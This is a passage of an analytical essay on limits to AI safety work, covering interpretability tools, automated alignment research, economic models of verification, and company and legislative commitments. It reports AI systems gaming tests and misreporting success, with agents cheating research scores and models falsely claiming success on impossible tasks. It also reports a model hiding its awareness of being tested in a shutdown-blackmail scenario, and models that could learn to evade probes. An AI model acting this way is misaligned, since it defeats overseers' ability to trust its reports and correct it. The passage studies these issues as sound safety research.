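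Training the replacement takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take about 210 H100-hours for an open model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for one with 9 billion. At the rough rental price used earlier, $16,000 a year per H100, the larger run would cost about $7,000.

Experts label features, group them and work out what the result means. Anthropic said in 2025 that this took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, each satisfying explanation takes an average of 12 hours. At $200 an hour, or about $400,000 a year, three such explanations would cost about as much as the $7,000 training run. One person would need about three years to attempt all 2,100 questions in the largest test suite Kaur examined,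 and would get satisfying explanations for about 525.

Compute may matter more for the largest models. The 9-billion-parameter model needed an estimated 18 times as much compute as the 2-billion-parameter model, so compute grew almost with the square of model size. At that rate, a 900-billion-parameter model would need about 28 million H100-hours, which would cost about $50 million or take a month on all the chips estimated earlier for Anthropic's safety work. Two estimates are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and researchers could choose a smaller replacement.

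Some of the method's gaps would remain with any amount of computing power. Because it copies the attention patterns, it can't explain them. When Haiku correctly picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the trace mostly showed that it answered "B" because option B was marked as important, and left out how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, the trace of the disguised words was almost entirely error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Red-teamers often use unusual inputs like this one.

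The replacement can also reach the same answer as the model in a different way. It predicted the effects of interventions fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers. Larger replacements were, if anything, slightly worse. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful explanations cover only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

### Translating activity into text

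*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that explains activations in ordinary language by training two language models together. The "verbaliser" writes a description of an activation, and the "reconstructor" predicts the original activation from that description alone.

Both begin as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. The researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that help the reconstructor recover the activation. Their measure of success is

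1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the pair does no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pair usually scores 0.3 to 0.4 after practising on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

Anthropic used the tool to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. A behavioural test would have revealed the wrong language but not the cause. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language long before the model began writing in it, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They found such examples in the data.

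The tool can also detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It refused without mentioning a test, but the tool's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool found test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model hardly ever mentioned it in most of them.

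That 5% mark is fairly low. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the whole transcript as test-aware if any one description mentioned a test. If only one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware (1 − 0.999^50). They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, although both were conversations about designing evaluations. The drop in measured awareness when they made the tests more realistic is better evidence that the tool works.

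Reading the descriptions takes much less expert time than circuit tracing. A program can grade them, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186. Experts spend their time designing the grader and confirming important findings by other means.

The verbaliser still needs substantial compute. It is as large as the model it describes, so each word of a description takes roughly as much compute as a word of the model's own output. If descriptions average 200 words, describing every token would take about 200 times as much compute as producing the tokens, so it makes sense to sample 50 points instead.

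The main weakness is that the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. The descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same as training continued, so more training of this kind probably wouldn't fix the problem. For example, a description of a passage about Korean royal records might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, especially if they recur over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model believed.

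### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in words, and to find out what caused it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

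This is partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The break-ins and other incidents of 2026 have also created more work for people who can investigate why a model misbehaved. Both trends increase the need for interpretability whether or not the tools improve, which supports premise 3.

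Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. The reasons Lindsey gives are largely about urgency, so these changes do not show that two of the best-funded teams in the field found full explanation impossible. A team might set aside a promising twenty-year project if it needed something that worked next year.

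### Compute, people or a better method

Money and larger models have not been enough so far. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after promising results on tiny models in 2023. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and features were much vaguer than their labels. For practical work such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

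The linear probe is one of the simpler interpretability tools. Researchers record a model's activations while it processes text about some concept, and average them to define a direction in activation space. They can then check whether later activations point the same way. This takes very little compute, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic used a probe on Mythos Preview to look for awareness of being tested, and detected it 8% to 17% of the time.

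Better methods seem to have helped more than scaling up old ones. In circuit tracing, adding features brought large but diminishing returns. Ameisen and colleagues got their biggest improvement by letting each feature affect all later layers instead of just one. With 10 million features in both cases, this raised their score from 0.37 to 0.61 on a measure of how completely the features explained an answer. Some of that gain probably came from extra compute, because the new design has many more parameters for the same number of features.

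The lack of an adequate method seems to be the binding constraint on full explanations. More chips or more people labelling features wouldn't explain attention patterns, although more researchers might find a better method sooner. Monitoring would benefit from both more chips, which would let a developer translate more of a model's activity, and more experts, who could establish which translations to trust.

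Both methods need a model's activations, which researchers outside the companies can't get through ordinary access to a frontier model. The circuit tracing software is free and works on popular open models, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

Researchers may also have made the problem harder than it needs to be. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons in large modern models are much more readable than researchers had thought. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles", the units he examined, have one main function. If he is right, researchers may be able to study a model's own neurons instead of a replacement for them, and so avoid many of the errors a replacement introduces. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but partly overstated,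 and reports that several interpretability researchers were less impressed than people outside the field. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out how billions of connections produce a particular decision.

### Automated explanations, and who checks them

The best argument that automation will remove the limit is that some of the work has already been automated. In 2025 an expert needed hours to explain one short answer from a model, and in 2026 a program could describe thousands of activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave this program to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents found the cause more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without seeing the training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses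 how to automate the research itself, and AI agents that do alignment research could take this automation much further.

Producing explanations faster leaves more of them to check. Suppose a system flags 1,000 suspicious decisions a day, and a tenth of them need a three-hour investigation. That takes 300 hours a day, or the work of about 38 full-time people. The bottleneck would then be checking explanations rather than writing them, much as Glasswing moved the bottleneck from finding software flaws to reviewing and repairing them.

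Experts make mistakes too, even in simple cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they could test each feature on every possible sum, and found that they had mislabelled several by relying on example texts. One feature that they took to mean "the answer ends in 5" actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. Similar mistakes about deception or refusal would be much harder to notice, because nobody can list every possible case.

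Compute can help check descriptions of a model's activations. A program can edit a description, turn it back into an activation and test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". When they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. A success is good evidence that the description captured something real, but a failure could mean either that the description was wrong or that the edit was too crude.

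Tests on deliberately misaligned models are also useful, since researchers know what the tool should find. However, researchers have to assume that a tool that finds planted problems will also find those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

Developers can also spoil a tool by training against it. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to represent dishonesty in a way the probe misses. The probe would detect less dishonesty in either case, so the developers would need another way to tell which had happened.

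## Whether AI can supply the scarce safety work

Premise 2 fails if AI programs can do the evaluators' work well enough. Economists have built models that support each side. In 2026, researchers began to test this directly by giving AI agents alignment problems to solve.

### Why checking might stay scarce

The most developed argument for premise 2 comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They number tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are for a machine, and give each task i two costs:

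cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t / S

K is computing power and the stored knowledge that makes it useful, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time before events show whether the work was good. That time can range from milliseconds, for a programmer whose code won't compile, to years, for an investor waiting to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experience lowers the cost to verify because an expert can often foresee the result. Compute lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the cost to verify.

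Suppose the expert earns $100 an hour, the result takes 10 hours to appear and S is 2. Verification then costs $500. If the work justifies only $300 of checking, nobody will check it, however cheap the agent is. An expert with an S of 4 could do it for $250 at the same wage, but the best experts may charge more than their extra speed is worth.

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". If agents are cheaper than people at 80% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The verifiable share, s_v, is the part of the agents' labour that people can afford to verify, and only that part adds to useful capacity:

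L_m = T_m + s_v · L_a

Here T_m is human time spent on work whose quality we can measure, L_a is the agents' labour, and L_m is the useful total. In the table, T_m is 10 units. The last column combines L_m with 10 units of human judgement, weighting them equally.

| Agents' labour | Verifiable share | Unverified labour | Useful total, L_m | Combined with judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 80 | 30 | 17.3 |
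| 1,000 | 20% | 800 | 210 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 980 | 30 | 17.3 |

Using ten times as many agents raises total useful output sevenfold if the verifiable share stays at 20%, but not at all if the share falls to 2%. The formula therefore doesn't by itself limit useful output, which stops growing only if the share falls about as fast as the number of agents grows.

The rest of their production function doesn't set a ceiling either. Its elasticity of substitution between measurable work and human judgement is 1, so enough measurable work can always make up for a fixed amount of judgement. With an elasticity of 0.5, the last column could never exceed 20. The scarcity in their model must come from the verifiable share, which they expect to shrink as agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes. AI safety is a difficult case because the result that matters is how a model behaves after its release.

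Part of the argument is true by definition. Once a program can do a check, such as running a standard test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues count it as measurable work and no longer as human judgement. Human judgement is then whatever machines can't yet check. We can't work out from that definition how much human judgement there is or how long it will last. Catalini and colleagues also don't estimate either cost from data.

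### Losing the people who could check

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will make experts scarcer. People become good at checking by first doing the work themselves, and junior staff do much of the work that AI takes over. In a simple version of the model, experience changes at the rate

dS/dt = T_m + T_sim − d · S

where T_sim is time spent on practice exercises and d is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date. If d is 10% a year and practice of all kinds adds one unit a year, experience settles at 10. If automation then halves the practice, experience falls towards 5, and the cost to verify eventually doubles. The fall is slow, though. Experience is still at 9.1 after two years and 7.5 after seven, so this process could hardly explain a shortage of evaluators in 2026.

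There is some evidence for the mechanism. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They were not significantly faster on average. Catalini and colleagues think that simulated practice could replace the lost experience and that AI could make such practice much better.

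Another part of their model counts against premise 2. When an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data, which helps the next agent do without the expert. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" because it destroys the expert's livelihood. A safety team with too few experts could use the same process to turn a little expert time into a lot of automated checking.

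### If compute can do every kind of work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable.

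Under these assumptions, firms eventually automate every bottleneck because their incentive to do so keeps growing. If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would rise as everything else became plentiful, until it was worth using even a very large amount of compute to do it. Once every bottleneck is automated, output grows as fast as compute. Restrepo gets a similar result for science, where the growth of compute sets the pace of discovery once AI can do all the essential research.

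Suppose an expert's safety check costs $500 and a program could do an equally good one with $5,000 of compute. If the price of a given AI result falls fivefold each year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the program's check will cost $1,000 after one year and $200 after two. The program would therefore become cheaper than the expert in less than two years.

But Restrepo assumes that such a program will exist, which contradicts premise 2. His results also describe the long run, and a bottleneck that compute removes in 2040 could do a lot of harm before then.

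Catalini and colleagues do allow companies to use AI to verify AI, at a cost that falls as compute grows. But they add a penalty, which they assume is large, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. The two models therefore differ largely in their assumptions about how good AI's checks are, which people can test.

### Nine agents against two researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of AI agents working on a known alignment problem. People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Researchers imitate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one, then measuring how much of the stronger model's ability the lessons bring out:

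performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with perfect lessons, a result of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6%, and 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour, the rate researchers received in a later study. The agents did much better on roughly the same budget, but unlike the researchers, they were free to invent new methods.

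The best method also worked on other kinds of problem, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The runner-up worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method, in a simple way, so a better attempt might succeed. So far, the agents have solved the problem only on small models, where experiments are quick.

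The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to give that answer, ignoring the teacher. Agents ran code to see whether it worked, when the task was to predict whether it would. They also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but they hadn't predicted any of them, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

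Besides supervising the agents, people still helped by suggesting where each should start. The nine agents made much faster progress when each got a different, deliberately vague suggestion than when they all chose for themselves and settled on similar ideas. However, writing nine vague suggestions takes very little expert time.

Wen and colleagues also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. That counts against premise 2, at least for problems with a clear score. They chose this problem partly because it has a clear score. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

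### Ten failures and 28 researchers

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It tested whether agents could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score based on three to five tests. The score was zero unless results improved on every test.

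The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chip it used for training, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

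The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best. Test scores depend partly on luck, so even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The improvement on unseen tests is better evidence, because nobody used those tests to pick the top method.

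The side effects may also be larger than the headline result suggests. The best methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, which is hard to explain by chance. In five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so it passed a check that could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In the Anthropic blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also describe a trial on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the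 comparison overstates how well it did. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to showing that agents can do this work on a commercial model.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had just resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards. If it has blind spots, they may have affected all three steps, and the true number could be higher than 39.

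### Who builds the tests

Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods that do well on them, and people should refine the best ones. Human guidance on the methods added little, since agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

People did little of the work in this study. They accepted a test only after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model. With four to six tests for each failure, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, or no more than about 50 hours at a minute each. But this checking was quick only because other researchers had already built the tests, some over several years. The study also needed a variety of tests, because agents that optimised for a single one found methods that didn't work elsewhere.

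*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at research where the goal is to create a benchmark. People still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas, and current agents weren't good enough at finding where another agent had cheated. This fits with the August result. Agents may need little guidance to improve a score but a lot of help deciding what it should measure.

Some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If it took two days to see whether a method had worked, 150 attempts would take 300 machine-days. Abundant compute would help by letting a company run the attempts at the same time, but somebody would still have to recognise the failure first.

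### Errors that look right

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research even if none of them intended to. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in a situation nobody can safely try.

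Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but the argument is that reviewers will find an AI's mistakes harder to catch. Training rewards an agent for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may also be unlike any mistake a person would make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Reviewers who receive far more research will also have less time for each piece.

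Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of study, while a model that is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal, passes half the time. If the studies are independent, someone who starts at even odds should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1% after ten passes. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another ninety studies of the same kind would hardly change it. Agents could easily produce those ninety studies, which might reassure a careless reader.

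In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous model.

Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in research done by AI than in equally difficult research done by humans. But Bowkis and colleagues cite worrying results from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Such false reports are easy to catch when the researcher knows the task is impossible. To study harder cases, Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, then testing whether AI help lets non-experts reach the right answer.

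Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. That model could then work on aligning smarter ones. Anthropic adds that better ways for weak models to teach strong ones could help train agents for research that has no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues see a difficulty in knowing when the training has worked, since people would have to judge the same tasks they judge badly.

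### Combining human and AI judgement

If people and AI make different mistakes, a combination of the two could be more accurate than either. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 people recruited online and 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people voting on the answer were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have scored 78.0%.

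Some of that potential gain probably comes from lucky guesses. The study also gives a rough measure of the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues worry about. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, while people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's. Adding a person therefore brought in more new information than adding another company's AI.

Nobody has found a reliable way to use that information. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even with the best rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two sources was more accurate.

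AI help made people less useful as a check. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided groups got the right answer 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw three suggested answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Help from Gemini that split the task into parts had a similar effect. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the help made people more accurate when the model was right.

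The raters weren't safety experts, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models often get wrong, so the percentages don't apply to a frontier company. The results still suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing them evidence without a verdict.

### Asking staff to explain their research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a different use of scarce human judgement. Independent auditors would pick a piece of a company's research, study it, and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible, as in a thesis defence. Staff couldn't use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

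Some researchers already admit to losing track. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.

Auditors could check a random sample of projects, because the aim is to detect a general loss of understanding. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while a failure rate of 5% would require 90 audits for the same chance.

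No frontier company has published a requirement like this, so nobody knows how well it would work or how much it would delay research. The auditors would need as much technical knowledge as the staff they question, which would add to the demand for people who are already scarce. An audit also wouldn't establish that a model is safe. Staff would have to explain how they built and tested it, but not the root causes of its behaviour, since nobody in the industry can reliably explain those.

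### What compute can buy now

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work into running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular model safer. Running experiments is the easiest to automate because it takes nearly the same skills as other AI research, which companies are already automating. He puts test design in the second type, conceptual work, where an agent has no reliable signal of progress to follow.

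The 2026 experiments support that distinction. A developer can now have AI make hundreds of attempts to fix a known failure, including the literature reviews, code and training runs they require. AI can also generate attacks from a fixed list of harms and do a first reading of millions of transcripts. For these tasks, premise 2 is already false or nearly so, although evidence from full-size commercial models is still limited.

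Compute can't yet produce trustworthy decisions about which failures matter, whether a test measures them, or whether a collection of results justifies a release. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) adds the question of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. An AI can offer an opinion on all of these, but people have no dependable way to tell when the opinion is wrong, and a second AI may well make the same mistake.

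Automating the rest of the work still lets each expert handle more projects. Suppose a safety project takes 100 hours, with 70 for devising and running experiments and 30 for choosing the tests and judging the results. If agents take over the 70 hours, the same expert can handle 3.3 times as many projects. But if cheap agents lead a company to start ten times as many, choosing tests and judging results will take 300 hours instead of 30, and the company's shortage of experts will be worse than before.

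## When a shortage of safety work slows AI development

When a company has more safety work than its experts can finish, it can delay the model until they catch up or release it on schedule with less testing. The limit on safety work is enforced if it delays the release, and unenforced if the company can test less instead. Premise 4, that development must wait for safety work, is true only where the limit is enforced.

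### One developer under three rules

Suppose a developer has a new model that needs 240 evaluator-days of testing. The developer's six evaluators would take 40 working days, but the schedule allows ten.

If nothing requires the tests, the developer releases the model on day 10 with a quarter of them finished. If it has promised to finish them, it may wait longer, but in this example it stops waiting when a rival releases a similar model on day 20. If the law requires approval, the developer waits all 40 days. The table also shows what happens with 12 evaluators.

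| Rule | Evaluators | Release day | Tests finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 6 | 10 | 25% |
| No requirement | 12 | 10 | 50% |
| Voluntary promise | 6 | 20 | 50% |
| Voluntary promise | 12 | 20 | 100% |
| Compulsory approval | 6 | 40 | 100% |
| Compulsory approval | 12 | 20 | 100% |

If approval isn't required before release, adding six evaluators doubles the number of finished tests but doesn't change the release date. If approval is required, the developer releases 20 days earlier with the extra evaluators, and finishes every test with or without them. If the developer has only made a voluntary promise, the effect depends on whether a rival appears.

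Even compulsory approval may not slow progress much. If a developer finishes a model every 60 working days, a 40-day test delays each release by 40 days, but a new model still comes out every 60 days. The pace falls only if testing takes longer than 60 days. The developer can also use a model awaiting approval to help build the next one, unless the rule also covers internal use.

### What the companies did

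Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment is an example of an unenforced limit. Companies can also change the promise itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, a future level of safeguards, by the time it had a model that needed the level below, ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 in May 2025 because tests suggested it might help a novice build a biological weapon. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had by then listed the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, so it weakened only its preparation for later models.

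Other promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A bill that Sen. Schiff (2026) and others introduced in July would let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first.

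Some companies have delayed releases without being legally required to. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, while selected partners used it to find flaws in their software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic was waiting partly for other organisations to fix flaws, and more evaluators would not have sped up those repairs.

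In the clearest case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of people from capability teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 more. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

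This fits premise 4 better than a late release does, because the delay affects development itself. It also suggests that labour was one of the limits, because if safety teams had needed only more chips, Anthropic could have provided them without moving anyone. But it counts against premise 3. If engineers can switch to safety work within weeks, at least part of the shortage can be fixed faster than by training research supervisors, which takes years.

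Tech Trenches is sceptical about Anthropic's pretraining delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. Still, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, but outsiders can't check how long it lasted or whether Anthropic finished the safety work it was meant for.

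### The accord and Amodei's proposals

President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, he signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models. On 29 September he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed. NPR reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether those models follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

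On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed with the government to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. A committee of its board will aim to review compliance by then. None of these milestones requires a company to delay a release until it has the auditor's findings. But six large companies need auditors within the same four weeks, which increases demand for people who are already scarce.

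In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency or authorised private organisations would test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

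In September Anthropic's CEO went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his November proposals, which also cover training and internal use. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, and meet safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

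Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, during which safety research can continue. Amodei has said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He also argues that the public is endangered if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

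Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched these proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

### The bills of December 2026

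*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would use testers differently.

| Proposal | Who would test | What a developer would have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No routine approval and no binding federal safety standards |
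| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests before internal use and before release |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would do most to make premise 4 true. It would let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the government's current approach, so the government's vetting may already be less voluntary than it sounds.

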